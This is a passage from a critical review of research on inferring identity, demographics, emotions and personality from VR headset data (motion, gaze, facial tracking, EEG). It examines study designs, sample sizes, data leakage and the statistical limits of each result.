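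There is less evidence on identification across apps. *BehaVR* (2023), which used the same participants as *VR ProfiLens*, tested identification both within and across commercial apps. Accuracy reached 100% for many apps, with face and body motion performing best. Within one app, accuracy reached up to 90% with about 20 seconds of these two streams and up to 85% with about 50 seconds of gaze. But with only 20 candidates, height and reach might be enough to distinguish everyone, so these results do not show that a person's style of movement carries over from one app to another.

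### Age, gender and body size

A model can also infer the attributes of people who were not in its training data. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players and turned their answers into 50 binary attributes. They trained a model on head and hand movements from the first 1,024 frames of each recording, roughly 7 to 17 seconds, then averaged its predictions over 100 recordings per person. No participant was in both the training and test sets, and the test used equal numbers from both classes, so random guessing would score 50% on every attribute.

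| Attribute | Accuracy per person | What the result may rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on the controllers | 92% | Habit and equipment |
| Height | 87% | Measured almost directly |
| Weight | 85% | Partly height |
| Foot length | 85% | Partly height |
| Controller model | 85% | Equipment |
| Age | 78% | Unclear |
| Marital status | 73% | Probably age |
| Income | 69% | Possibly age |
| Arm span | 69% | Reach |
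| Sex | 63% | Partly height |
| Political orientation | 58% | Unclear |
| Physical fitness | 55% | No better than guessing |

The scores for body size are inflated because Nair and colleagues usually left out people in the middle of the range for numerical attributes. Only 191 of the 838 players who gave their height entered the analysis. Even with this easier task and a physical trait to predict, the model put about one person in eight in the wrong group. Some of the significance tests are also too optimistic. For reaction time, the researchers counted 140 test results from only 98 people, so some people counted more than once.

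Nair and colleagues warn that attributes such as marital status may be predictable only because they correlate with age. This may not matter to an advertiser, but it means that a model that predicts marital status may be detecting only age. The controller result raises a similar doubt about identification. If the motion data reveals a player's equipment, and players keep the same equipment between sessions, some of the 94% accuracy among 55,541 people may come from recognizing the hardware.

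Results for gender vary widely. Jarin and colleagues, with 20 participants, report an F1 score of 94 for gender from body motion in rhythm games, compared with 63% accuracy for sex among the Beat Saber players. The lower figure probably understates how well body motion can predict sex, since height alone separates men from women more accurately in most populations. Over 80% of the surveyed players were male, so the model had few women to learn from, and the researchers were not trying to build the best possible model for any one attribute.

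Jarin and colleagues' scores for each type of app suggest that height explains much of their gender result. They counted a height estimate as correct if it was within five centimetres.

| App group | Height | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 100 | 94 |
| Archery | 90 | 92 |
| Shooting | 90 | 90 |
| Social | 80 | 85 |
| Knuckle-walking | 69 | 78 |
| Handling objects | 52 | 75 |
| Flight | 44 | 65 |

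Apps with lower scores for inferring height also have lower scores for inferring gender. Players sit in a flight simulator and lean in a knuckle-walking game, so the headset's height above the floor is a poor indicator of how tall they are. Adding facial movement raised the gender scores in the knuckle-walking and object-handling apps, where body measurements were least informative.

### What eye sensors add

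Gaze scored only 49 to 60 for gender, age and ethnicity in *VR ProfiLens*, whereas eye data did well in *You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset*. The second paper reanalysed two experiments its own team had run. In one, 34 people walked outdoors and sorted virtual targets while wearing augmented-reality glasses that recorded only head movement. In the other, 35 people guided a virtual robot arm using a VR headset that recorded the head, controllers and eyes. Some trials added a second task, such as mental arithmetic.

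| Target | Best F1 in augmented reality | Best F1 in VR | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 80 | 97 | 3 |
| Age (younger or older) | About 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Gender | 60 | 82 | 50 |

The researchers replaced raw height with changes in head position so that the scores would not simply reflect how tall people were. To see which sensors mattered in VR, they retrained the model on one type of data at a time. Eye data worked best for identifying people in six of seven actions. Controller movements were more useful for predicting age when participants moved the robot by hand, and head and eye data contributed most to predicting gender.

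This supports the claim that eye sensors help, but it doesn't show that they explain the whole gap between the two technologies, because the augmented-reality glasses also lacked tracked controllers and the tasks were different. The age comparison is especially weak. The augmented-reality participants were 19 to 29 years old, so the model had to separate people under 25 from people only slightly older, while the VR participants were 23 to 69. The researchers caution against comparing the two directly.

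Differences in eye data and participants' ages mostly explain the conflict with *VR ProfiLens*, and both results can be correct. Tricomi and colleagues used pupil size and how far each eye was open, not gaze direction, and they kept the raw values because these differ between people. Pupils tend to get smaller with age, which would help a model trained on adults from 23 to 69. *VR ProfiLens* had no pupil data, and its participants were all between 20 and 40.

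The weak results are therefore closer to what a developer could achieve on a headset that shares only gaze direction. Anyone with access to pupil size might do better, although scene brightness, which was similar for everybody in the robot experiment, would vary between apps.

Gaze direction can also be good for identifying people but poor for profiling them. In *BehaVR* it identified people with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Identification only requires that a person's signal be consistent and different from other people's, so even a small calibration error specific to one wearer could help. To infer gender, a model needs a signal that generally differs between men and women.

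### Pooling sessions under one person

Identification matters for psychological inference because it lets a company combine evidence from separate sessions. A few minutes of movement may reveal little about a person's temperament, but a company that can link fifty anonymous sessions to the same user can average fifty weak estimates. If one of the linked accounts lists an attribute, the company may not need to infer it.

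Suppose a model estimates extraversion on a scale from 0 to 100, and its estimate for one session is typically off by 20 points. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average over *k* sessions is 20/√*k*, so 16 sessions reduce it to 5 points. Suppose the model also adds 10 points to every tall user's estimate. Averaging doesn't remove those points, because they are present in every session.

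The same reasoning applies to correlations. The table shows how a single-session correlation of 0.3 between estimate and trait grows with the number of sessions, depending on how much of the error variance repeats from session to session. The percentages are the accuracy of sorting people into the upper and lower halves of the trait.

| Sessions averaged | No error repeats | Half the error repeats | All the error repeats |
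|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (60%) | 0.30 (60%) | 0.30 (60%) |
| 10 | 0.71 (75%) | 0.39 (63%) | 0.30 (60%) |
| 100 | 0.95 (90%) | 0.40 (63%) | 0.30 (60%) |

The survey of Beat Saber players by Nair and colleagues provides a test because it reports accuracy both for single recordings and after averaging 100 per person. The last column below shows the accuracy a majority vote over 100 recordings would reach if the model were equally accurate for everyone and its errors were independent.

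| Attribute | One recording | 100 recordings averaged | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 77% | 87% | Over 99% |
| Age | 65% | 78% | Over 99% |
| Country | 60% | 82% | 98% |
| Sex | 57% | 63% | 90% |
| Physical fitness | 54% | 55% | 80% |

Averaging helped with most attributes, but much less than it would have if the errors were independent, so the model must have repeated many of its errors about the same people. Errors are especially likely to repeat across recordings of one game, since the player makes similar movements on the same equipment. Linking a person's sessions from different apps could remove errors caused by a particular game, but sessions wrongly linked from another person would add new ones. Linking would not help if the model treated height as a sign of confidence, because it would misjudge the same tall people in every app where they stand up.

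## Emotion, attention and other passing states

Fear, interest and mental effort come and go within seconds or minutes. To test whether a signal reveals such a state, researchers need to know what the person was feeling or doing at that moment. The method they use to establish this can affect the resulting score as much as the choice of sensor.

### How researchers label feelings

Psychologists describe emotions in two main ways. One uses categories, most often Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise), usually with neutral as a seventh class. The other uses scales for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense or activating it is). Terror and delight are both high in arousal but have opposite valence. Sadness and contentment also differ in valence, but both are usually low in arousal.

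Emotion labels usually come from what participants report, or from the emotion researchers chose a clip to evoke. Participants report feelings from memory and may struggle to pick one word for a mixture. A label taken from the clip is the same for every viewer, so it is wrong for anyone who reacts differently. Kumar, Delaney and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of Affective States in Virtual Reality Environments using EEG*, showed ten people twelve one-minute VR videos from a public collection sorted by valence and arousal. The median ratings generally matched the intended groups, but individual ratings varied widely within every group.

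Public datasets for this research are small. *Through the Eyes of Emotion* (Yang, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier ones, VREED, PEM360 and CEAP-360VR, with 34, 32 and 32 participants. All three record eye movements and signals such as heart activity while people watch 360-degree videos, and label emotions by valence and arousal. Yang and colleagues present theirs as the first VR dataset to use Ekman's emotion categories and to include video of the area around the eyes.

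### Eyes

Brightness can change the pupil's diameter by several millimetres, whereas mental effort usually widens it by less than half a millimetre. Frightening film scenes are often dark, so a model that appears to detect fear might be detecting darkness. Researchers can match the brightness of their scenes, or measure how each wearer's pupils respond to changes in brightness alone and subtract that response.

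People tend to blink less during visually demanding tasks and more when they are tired. Fixations show what somebody is looking at and for how long. They are good evidence of attention but weaker evidence of the feeling behind it. Bozkir and colleagues mention a study in which some people worried that a headset could tell they were attracted to someone because they couldn't stop looking. But a stain on the other person's shirt could also cause a long look.

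Yang and colleagues tested how much eye data reveals about emotion. They added two infrared cameras to an HTC Vive Pro Eye headset to film the area around each eye, including the brow, 120 times a second. Each of the 26 participants, aged 20 to 41, watched 14 film clips on a curved virtual screen, two for each of seven emotion classes. Twenty people saw one set of clips and six saw another, for 28 clips in all. After each clip, the participant went back through it with a researcher, marked the parts where they had felt something, named the emotion and rated its intensity from 1 to 10. The researchers gave the models the data from the point where the rating reached about six until the end of the clip.

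They trained one model on gaze direction and pupil size, one on the eye-region video, and one on both. In each round of the main experiments, they trained on 16 of the first 20 people and tested on the other four. For some tests, they then calibrated the model by training it further on a little labelled data from the person being tested. Guessing at random among the seven classes would be right 14% of the time, but always answering "happy" would be right about 25% of the time, because happiness accounts for about a quarter of the labelled time in the first set. The table shows accuracy on one-second windows.

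| Test | Gaze and pupil | Eye-region video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, no calibration | 29% | 44% | 44% |
| Calibrated on the first 10% of each recording, tested on the rest | 49% | 82% | 85% |
| Calibrated on one clip per emotion, tested on the other | 25% | 55% | 71% |
| Six people with the second set of clips, five calibration windows per emotion | 18% | 55% | 62% |

For new people, predictions from gaze and pupil size were little better than always guessing the same answer. Lengthening the windows to 15 seconds helped somewhat, raising accuracy to 40%. Video of the eye region was clearly more informative, and combining it with gaze and pupil size gave 52% accuracy with two-second windows.

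These tests separated participants but not clips, so the training data included recordings of other people watching every test clip. A model could therefore recognise a clip from its brightness, or from where the action draws the eye, and repeat the label that usually goes with it. In one check, Yang and colleagues replaced each person's report of when an emotion began with an estimate based on the other 19 viewers. The combined model then scored 85% and 72% in the two calibrated tests on the first set of clips, almost the same as before. They take this as evidence that the labels are reliable, but a model could get the same scores by learning which moments of a film usually move people, without detecting whether a particular viewer was moved.

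The order of the clips is another problem. After the neutral and surprise clips, everyone saw happiness, sadness, anger, disgust and fear in that order, with the two clips for each emotion back to back. Anything that changed slowly during the session, such as a slipping headset or tiring eyes, would differ between emotions but be similar across the two clips for each emotion. Close-up video of the eyes would show a slipping headset clearly. This could explain part of the 71%. The 85% has the further weakness that its calibration and test data came from the same recordings.

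The six-person experiment used new people and new clips, but it calibrated the model on windows from those same clips. Even with this calibration, the model using only gaze and pupil size scored below the 20% it would have got by always answering "angry". None of the experiments tested a model on new people and new clips without calibration, which is the situation an app would face with a stranger.

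Apps on Meta's headsets also receive only gaze direction, so the better scores are more relevant to what a headset maker could attempt than to what an ordinary developer could.

### Faces

A headset covers the upper half of the face, hiding the brows and eyes from outside observers and restricting their movement. In *Exploring Spontaneous Emotion Recognition from Face Tracking in Head-Mounted Displays*, Domingo-Ajenjo, Palacios-Ibañez and colleagues (2026) tracked faces from inside the headset, using the Meta Quest Pro's own sensors. They showed emotional pictures to 26 people and videos to another 23, and recorded 63 facial movement values 50 times a second. They used the 15% of the data that differed most from the average face to animate an avatar. One expert watched 6,279 one-second animations and labelled each as one of the six target emotions, neutral, or an unrelated movement such as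 a yawn.

The researchers reduced the two largest classes, leaving 3,516 windows. They trained a separate classifier for each class and chose the class with the highest score. No participant appeared in both the training and test data. Balanced accuracy here measures how well the classifiers distinguish each class from all the others, so guessing would score 50%.

| Class | Windows correctly identified | Balanced accuracy |
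|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 447 of 492 | 94% |
| Sadness | 352 of 536 | 80% |
| Surprise | 402 of 620 | 79% |
| Disgust | 285 of 446 | 79% |
| Neutral | 254 of 400 | 77% |
| Fear | 126 of 260 | 72% |
| Unrelated movement | 168 of 400 | 68% |
| Anger | 53 of 362 | 55% |

Overall, the system was right about 59% of the time, while always answering "surprise" would have been right 18% of the time. Smiles were easy to detect. The anger classifier relied mostly on lowered brows and tightened eyelids, and the system usually mistook anger for fear, neutral or sadness.

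The expert's labels came from the same facial movement values that the models received. The scores therefore measure how well a model reproduces one person's reading of an avatar's face, not whether the wearer was happy or angry. Participants in the video group rated their own feelings after each clip, but the researchers did not train the models on those ratings. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out most of the moments when people's faces were nearly still, which make up much of a session. They had also screened out volunteers with raised scores for depression or anxiety.

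Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research on facial expressions has confused several questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers infer the feelings behind them, and how observers respond to a face's appearance, whatever the person feels. Domingo-Ajenjo and colleagues' scores concern appearance, which is enough for animating an avatar because the avatar only has to look like it is smiling. Profiling a person's emotions also requires a reliable link between the smile and the feeling.

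### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers challenged the link between facial movements and emotions in a 2019 review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they examined more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that typical study designs miss how differently people convey and interpret emotions in real life.

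A scowl reveals anger only if angry people scowl often (reliability) and people who are not angry scowl rarely (specificity). But angry people may smile politely or keep still, and people also scowl when they concentrate or when the light is too bright.

When an emotion is rare, most of the expressions associated with it can occur when people don't feel it. Suppose people are angry 2% of the time, and scowl in 30% of the moments when they are angry and 5% of all others. Out of 10,000 moments, they would be angry in 200 and scowl in 60 of those. They would also scowl in 490 of the other 9,800. Only 60 of the 550 scowls, or 11%, would come from anger, so a system that detected every scowl perfectly and took each one as a sign of anger would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

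Even people who try to show the same emotion do it in different ways. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial movements. When other people judged the photographs, their answers depended on whether they also saw the scenario.

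There is also evidence that facial expressions reflect emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed thousands of natural reactions by people in North America, Europe and Japan to 2,185 videos. The average facial response to a video strongly predicted the average feeling it produced. Facial movements largely had the same meaning in different cultures, although expressions in Japan were often subtler. Individual expressions varied a great deal, and only part of that variation reflected differences in what people felt.

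This result and Barrett's objection can both be right. Averaging over many viewers cancels out individual habits, such as smiling when nervous, so a company testing an advertisement on a large audience could learn a lot from faces. A company trying to read one person can't average those habits away.

The psychologist Dacher Keltner and a co-author had earlier defended the science of universal expressions against a newspaper article by Barrett. The dispute was partly about whether people everywhere interpret expressions in the same way. Even if observers all agree that a face looks angry, they may be wrong about what the person feels.

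Context would help a profiler interpret facial expressions, and a VR app has plenty of it. If a monster has just appeared, a raised brow probably means fear rather than interest. But the app could have predicted fear from the monster alone, so a fair test has to measure how much facial data improves that prediction.

### Arousal without a named emotion

A system that infers only arousal avoids much of Barrett's objection, because it doesn't have to match particular facial movements to particular emotions. But its signals still have causes other than arousal, and the best-documented VR test with EEG found a modest effect.

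In *Decoding subjective emotional arousal from EEG during an immersive virtual reality experience* (2021), Hofmann, Klotzsche and colleagues recorded EEG from 30 electrodes while volunteers took two virtual rollercoaster rides with a 30-second break between them, about four and a half minutes in total. Each person did this once with their head still and once moving it freely. Afterwards they watched a replay and turned a dial to show how emotionally exciting each moment had been. The researchers compared the most and least exciting thirds of each person's ride in one-second segments and discarded the middle third.

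The analysis focused on alpha waves, which cycle about 8 to 13 times a second and tend to weaken at the back of the head as arousal rises. Of the 45 people who took part, 26 provided usable EEG with the head still and 19 with free movement. A classifier predicted arousal correctly 61% of the time in both conditions, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's own ratings, so the result doesn't show that a model can predict arousal from the EEG of someone it wasn't trained on.

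Hofmann and colleagues also checked for leakage between neighbouring seconds by testing on longer continuous stretches. The average AUROC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.61 with the head still and 0.60 with free movement. The scores fell to 0.57 and 0.59 when they removed the break, during which participants were calm but also had much less to look at. These averages were still above chance, but the model beat chance convincingly for only three of the 26 people with their heads still and five of the 19 who moved.

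Alpha waves respond to attention as well as emotion. *EEG Alpha Power Is Modulated by Attentional Changes during Cognitive Tasks* reports that alpha weakened when 41 people looked around a virtual cabin with no task to do, and weakened more the first time than the second. A change in alpha during a rollercoaster loop may therefore reflect attention as well as excitement.

Kumar and colleagues' ten-person study shows how easily a search through EEG data can produce apparent findings. They correlated four frequency bands at 32 electrodes with ratings of valence, arousal, liking and dominance (the feeling of control), testing for positive and negative links separately. About 51 of these 1,024 tests would pass a 5% threshold by chance, and the paper lists 38 that passed. The study didn't train a classifier, so it reports no accuracy to compare with chance. Kumar and colleagues call the results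 promising but acknowledge that muscle tension and eye movements may have contributed to them.

EEG can also reveal what a person is looking at, which is easy to confuse with what they feel. The brain responds differently to an angry face and a neutral one, and researchers can detect this difference in people wearing a headset. A model can use it to identify which face the wearer sees, but the wearer may be calm even when the face is angry.

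Arousal alone is also an incomplete guide for anyone who wants to influence a person, because delight and alarm can produce the same level of arousal. A salesperson would want to continue with a delighted customer and stop with an alarmed one. Experimental chatbots that adapt to heart rate and pupil size face the same ambiguity.

### Mental workload and the intention to select

Mental workload is easier to label than emotion because researchers can set it by making a task harder. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted the difficulty level of a video game from EEG. But harder levels usually put more on the screen, which also changes brain activity and pupil size. A cleaner test would change only the demand, for instance by asking people to remember either two or seven digits while they look at a blank wall.

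Researchers can also set a person's intention by instruction. Headsets that let people select things by looking at them have to distinguish a glance from a command. In *Anticipation Before Action*, Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference in EEG. They asked 28 people wearing a mixed-reality headset, which overlays virtual objects on the real room, to look at an icon for three-quarters of a second. Before each trial, they told participants either to select the icon or only to observe it. Participants' eyes did the same thing in both cases, so gaze alone could not show whether they intended to select the icon.

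With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Models trained separately for each person averaged 78% with the best of five designs and reached 97% for one participant. On people who were not in the training data, the best design scored 69%, but that test held out only a tenth of the participants, or about three people. Its confidence interval of 67% to 71% appears to come from resampling trials, not people, which would make it too narrow. The researchers ran the conditions in blocks. If a person's training and test trials came from the same blocks, the models could have picked up gradual changes in the recording, which may have raised the 78%.

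The signal may reflect uncertainty rather than intention. Chiossi and colleagues studied a slow negative voltage that builds up while someone waits for an expected event. They found it was strongest when people were only observing and would get no feedback, and concluded that it reflects uncertainty about what comes next. Someone who has decided to open an app knows what will happen, while an observer may not. The model may therefore do worse when a person intends to act but can't predict the result. Selecting an icon is also very different from intending to buy something, which can take days and involve many changes of mind.

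### Why a state is not a trait

A calm person trying a horror game might scream when a lift drops. Their pupils widen, their eyebrows rise, and a model correctly detects fear. If the company then labels this person "anxious", it mistakes a passing state for a lasting trait.

Psychologists measure passing states and lasting traits separately. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire, has one part about how people feel right now and another about how they generally feel. Hofmann and colleagues gave their volunteers the general part before the ride and used the dial to measure how excited they felt during it. People's general anxiety doesn't determine how they feel on a ride, and even a calm person can be terrified.

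Showing fear in one session is weak evidence that a user is anxious by temperament, even if the fear is detected perfectly. Suppose one user in ten is anxious, anxious users show fear in half their sessions, and everyone else shows it in one session in ten. Among 1,000 users, 50 anxious people and 90 calm ones would show fear in a given session, so a user who showed fear would still be more likely to be calm.

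If the same people played a second session and their reactions in the two were unrelated, 25 anxious users and nine calm ones would show fear both times, so most of those who did would be anxious. But if both sessions were the same horror game, most of the calm users who showed fear the first time might well do so again. A profiler would need to see people in varied situations and compare each person with others in the same scene, because fear in a frightening lift is better evidence about the lift than about the person.

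## Personality and other lasting traits

Watching a person in many situations is the surest way to infer a lasting trait from passing states, but it takes time. Most researchers have instead trained models to predict questionnaire scores from a single session lasting ten minutes to a few hours. Published accuracy ranges from below chance to about 90%, and the high figures come from small groups or weak tests.

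### Why a trait might show in gaze

People look at what interests or worries them, so people who are easily interested or worried should, over time, look at different things from people who aren't. *Eye Movements During Everyday Behavior Predict Personality Traits* (Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues, 2018) lists several laboratory findings of this kind. Optimists spent less time than pessimists looking at unpleasant pictures, such as images of skin cancer. People high in openness rested their eyes longer on parts of an abstract animation. People with strong perceptual curiosity, a desire for new sights and sounds, looked at more parts of a scene.

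Tsigeman, Zemliak and colleagues (2024), in *AI can see you*, discuss two explanations for why personality might be linked to gaze. One is that people pay more attention to material that matches their emotional dispositions, which would explain why people high in neuroticism look longer at threatening images. The other, trait activation theory, is that people show a trait only in situations where it is relevant. For example, a tidy person and an untidy one may behave identically in a museum, where there is nothing to tidy.

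The situation can also hide a trait altogether. Tsigeman and colleagues describe a waiting-room experiment in which people avoided looking at each other whatever their personality, and only 22% of their fixations fell on another person's face or body. They also cite evidence that people look at things in a more socially acceptable way when they know an eye tracker is recording them.

Even a real link may be of little use for profiling. A correlation of 0.2 between openness and fixation length would interest psychologists, but by the median-split formula it would place people in the correct half only 56% of the time. Researchers who use machine learning hope that combining many weak signals will work better than using any one of them.

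### A campus errand and a museum visit

Hoppe and colleagues gave 50 students and staff at an Australian university a head-mounted eye tracker and five Australian dollars each, and asked them to walk around the campus for about ten minutes and buy something. The participants then filled in a 60-question Big Five questionnaire and two questionnaires about curiosity. The researchers discarded eight recordings, mostly because the tracker had lost track of the eyes too often, which left 42 people.

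The researchers computed 207 features from the recordings, including fixation length, blink rate, pupil size, and short sequences of saccades. They then sorted the participants into low, medium and high thirds on each trait and trained a random forest to predict the third, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. They chose the features and the window length using one group of people and scored the final model on another, which avoids leakage from choosing features on the test cases.

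The F1 scores were 49 for extraversion, 46 for agreeableness, 43 for conscientiousness and 40 for neuroticism. The score for openness was 31, which is worse than guessing. Hoppe and colleagues say the predictions are not yet accurate enough for practical use.

They also report that the confidence intervals for the four successful traits do not overlap with those of their baselines, but they calculated these intervals from 100 training runs on the same 42 people. The intervals therefore show how much the result depends on randomness in the algorithm, not how much it would change with 42 different people.

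As a rough check, the F1 scores can be treated as the share of people the model classified correctly. Random guesses about 42 people would then match the extraversion result about 4% of the time, agreeableness 7%, conscientiousness 13% and neuroticism 21%. None of these four modest successes out of five is convincing alone, but together they are better evidence than any one of them. If the scores held up in a larger group, they would imply correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 between the model's predictions and the questionnaire results.

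Hoppe and colleagues also compared the model's predictions from the first and second halves of each recording, which correlated at 0.63 to 0.83, depending on the trait. Tsigeman and colleagues later quoted figures from this analysis as prediction accuracies, but those figures only measure how consistent the model's predictions were for the same person. The openness model was fairly consistent, at 0.64, but less accurate than guessing. A model can be consistent by responding to anything that stays the same about a person during a session, including the shape of their eyes or how the tracker sat on their nose.

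Consistency was lower between walking and shopping, at 0.39 to 0.63. The model's inferences about a person therefore depended partly on what the person was doing, as trait activation theory would predict.

Tsigeman and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. They recruited 35 Russian adolescents and analysed data from 30. Each spent ten minutes in an interactive museum of modern gadgets and about five minutes walking there and back with an experimenter. They computed the same 207 features and again divided people into thirds. They also added the three traits known as the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism and psychopathy.

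Tsigeman and colleagues tried eight algorithms on eight traits and three versions of the recording (the walk, the museum and both together), which makes 192 combinations. Forty-five of them scored above chance, with scores from 34 to 48. The highest was for neuroticism during the walk. They counted a trait as predictable only if at least two algorithms succeeded. This rule offers limited protection against chance results, because all the algorithms used the same 30 people, and a coincidence in that group could help several algorithms.

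The replication was partial. Extraversion and agreeableness were predictable in both studies. Conscientiousness was predictable on the campus errand but not in the museum or on the walk, and openness was predictable only in the newer study. The random forest, which Hoppe and colleagues had used, was one of the two least successful algorithms, with only four of 24 scores above chance. The best score from the full recording (42) was lower than the best from the short walk alone. Adolescents in a museum may show different traits from adults on an errand, but results from a few dozen people would also vary between studies if the links were weak.

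### Virtual shops, offices and games

A virtual scene could improve on both experiments because every participant sees the same objects, the designer can include situations that bring out a trait, and the headset tracks hand and head movements as well as eye movements. The first results from VR look much better.

In *Recognizing Personality Traits Using Consumer Behavior Patterns in a Virtual Retail Store* (2022), Khatri, Marín-Morales and colleagues put 60 people aged 18 to 36 in a virtual shop measuring six metres by six, and analysed data from 57 of them. Participants explored freely for up to four minutes, then bought crisps on a budget of €5 and shoes on a budget of €180. The researchers used only the headset and its controllers to record gaze, movement around the shop, posture and the handling of products. They split participants into high and low groups at the median of each trait,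 so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

When the researchers combined all the signals, accuracy was 61% to 78% with a single task and 79% to 85% with all three. Gaze alone reached 70% to 81% over the three tasks. Movement around the shop was the weakest signal.

The researchers' feature selection probably inflated these figures. As they describe it, they kept up to 50 features that best separated high scorers from low scorers, cut these to ten or fewer by testing which ones classified best, and then ran the cross-validation that produced the reported accuracy. They had apparently already used data from the people in the test groups to choose the features.

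This can produce high scores by chance alone. Suppose a researcher has 200 features with no connection to a trait. In a group of 57 people, about ten of the features will still have a correlation with the trait above 0.26 or below −0.26. Adding those ten together would classify about three-quarters of the same 57 people correctly, but only about half of new people.

Khatri and colleagues also reported Cronbach's alpha for each trait, which measures how consistently people answered its six questions. Because alpha is an estimate of reliability, it can be used to estimate the highest accuracy that a model given each person's true trait level could reach when predicting whether they scored above or below the median.

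| Trait | Cronbach's alpha | Approximate ceiling | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.55 | 76% | 85% |
| Extraversion | 0.68 | 81% | 79% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 81% | 81% |
| Openness | 0.72 | 82% | 79% |
| Neuroticism | 0.80 | 85% | 80% |

The model was most accurate on agreeableness, the trait that the questionnaire measured least reliably, and its accuracy exceeded the ceiling set by that reliability. Alpha can understate the reliability of a short scale that covers several sides of a trait, and with 57 people a score can pass the ceiling by luck. But the other four accuracies are also close to their ceilings, which would mean that a few minutes of shopping revealed nearly everything about a person that the questionnaire did. Data leakage is a likelier explanation. Khatri and colleagues themselves advise caution about the agreeableness result.

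Parra Vargas, Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of virtual reality and machine learning to assess personality traits*, ran a stricter test with a similar result. They recruited 83 adults and excluded six, four of them for unusual combinations of questionnaire scores. Participants played an employee in a virtual office, answering emails, chatting with colleagues and attending meetings with four virtual characters: an organiser, an emotional character, a logical one and a passive one.

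The researchers extracted 63 variables from participants' choices and 110 from eye tracking, such as how long they looked at one character while another was speaking. In the meetings, participants chose between replies written to represent different styles of decision-making. Eye-tracking variables made up at least half of those in each of the best models, and 11 of the 12 in the model for conscientiousness, even though the choices resembled questionnaire answers and so would be expected to reflect personality.

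Parra Vargas and colleagues tried five algorithms for each trait. They set aside a test group before choosing variables, so those people did not influence the choice. On this group, the best models reached 85% for extraversion, 83% for agreeableness, 77% for conscientiousness and 75% for openness and neuroticism.

Parra Vargas and colleagues say the test group had ten people, but accuracies of 83% and 75% are impossible with ten people. The reported figures fit groups of 12 or 13, with the models classifying 9 to 11 people correctly. Getting 9 out of 12 right is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 91%, and a coin toss would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The extraversion result, 11 out of 13, is stronger and is compatible with a true accuracy of about 58% to 96%. The researchers say it is imperative to repeat the study with a considerably larger sample.

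In *Prediction of Attention Groups and Big Five Personality Traits from Gaze Features*, Saboundji, Faragó and Firyaridi (2024) used a game in which 30 people searched for ten pictures of defective objects among 260 pictures floating in space. Each person played six rounds, four in a headset and two on an ordinary monitor. The researchers analysed data from 28 people, using only fixations and saccades. They divided people into thirds, as Hoppe and colleagues had, and kept training and test participants separate.

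With data from all four VR rounds, the best model for each trait scored between 42 and 55, compared with 33 for guessing. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested four types of model and increased the number of features until they found the best average F1. They also changed how they detected fixations after the thresholds from earlier work gave poor classification results. With 28 people, a score from guessing would typically vary by about nine points in either direction, so picking the best of several attempts can easily add a few points.

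The same people played the monitor rounds, so the two settings can be compared. Predictions of conscientiousness scored 52 in VR, but no model beat guessing on the combined monitor rounds. VR may bring out conscientiousness in a way that a monitor doesn't, or the 52 may be partly luck.

The table shows these results beside those from the campus errand. The two left columns divide people into thirds and the two right columns into halves, so the two sides are not directly comparable.

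| Trait | Hoppe and colleagues, campus | Saboundji and colleagues, VR game | Khatri and colleagues, VR shop | Parra Vargas and colleagues, VR office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 42 | 28 | 57 | 77 (12–13 in test) |
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| Extraversion | 49 | 55 | 79 | 85 |
| Agreeableness | 46 | 43 | 85 | 83 |
| Conscientiousness | 43 | 52 | 81 | 77 |
| Neuroticism | 40 | 46 | 80 | 75 |
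| Openness | 31 | 42 | 79 | 75 |

Extraversion ranks first in three of the four columns and was also among the more predictable traits in the museum. This is the closest these studies come to a repeated finding, and it is plausible because outgoing people may well look at and approach things differently. But extraversion tied for last in the virtual shop, and introversion was predicted poorly with every sensor in *VR ProfiLens*. None of these teams tested a finished model on people from another study, so it is unclear whether the models learned something about extraverts in general or only about the few dozen people who took part.

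### PersonalityScanner

*PersonalityScanner* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the VR experiments, addresses the problem of small samples by recording 150 people aged 18 to 35 during a simulated first day at a company. The participants rode a lift with strangers, tidied a desk, and gave a short welcome speech to their new colleagues, with ten minutes for each task. Language models controlled the virtual colleagues, who made eye contact and responded to speech and touch. The software sometimes messed up the desk again without warning, because the researchers expected conscientious people to keep tidying it.

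The system collected ten kinds of data, including video, speech, posture, eye tracking and facial movement values. Zhang and colleagues cut the recordings into 10-second clips, about 180 per person, and divided the clips 60/20/20 for training, development and testing. They do not say whether they kept all of each person's clips in the same set. If they divided the clips at random, each person in the test set would typically also have had more than a hundred clips in the training data.

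The scores suggest that any such leakage was limited. The model predicted a number for each trait, with a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores) of 0.85. If the researchers scaled the questionnaire scores in the usual way, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The model would then explain roughly 15% of the variation between people, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39 and 63% accuracy in sorting people into the upper and lower halves on a trait. A model that had recognised participants from their faces and voices should have done far better, so this modest score may be the most believable of the VR results. That depends on the scaling, however, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they scaled the scores this way.

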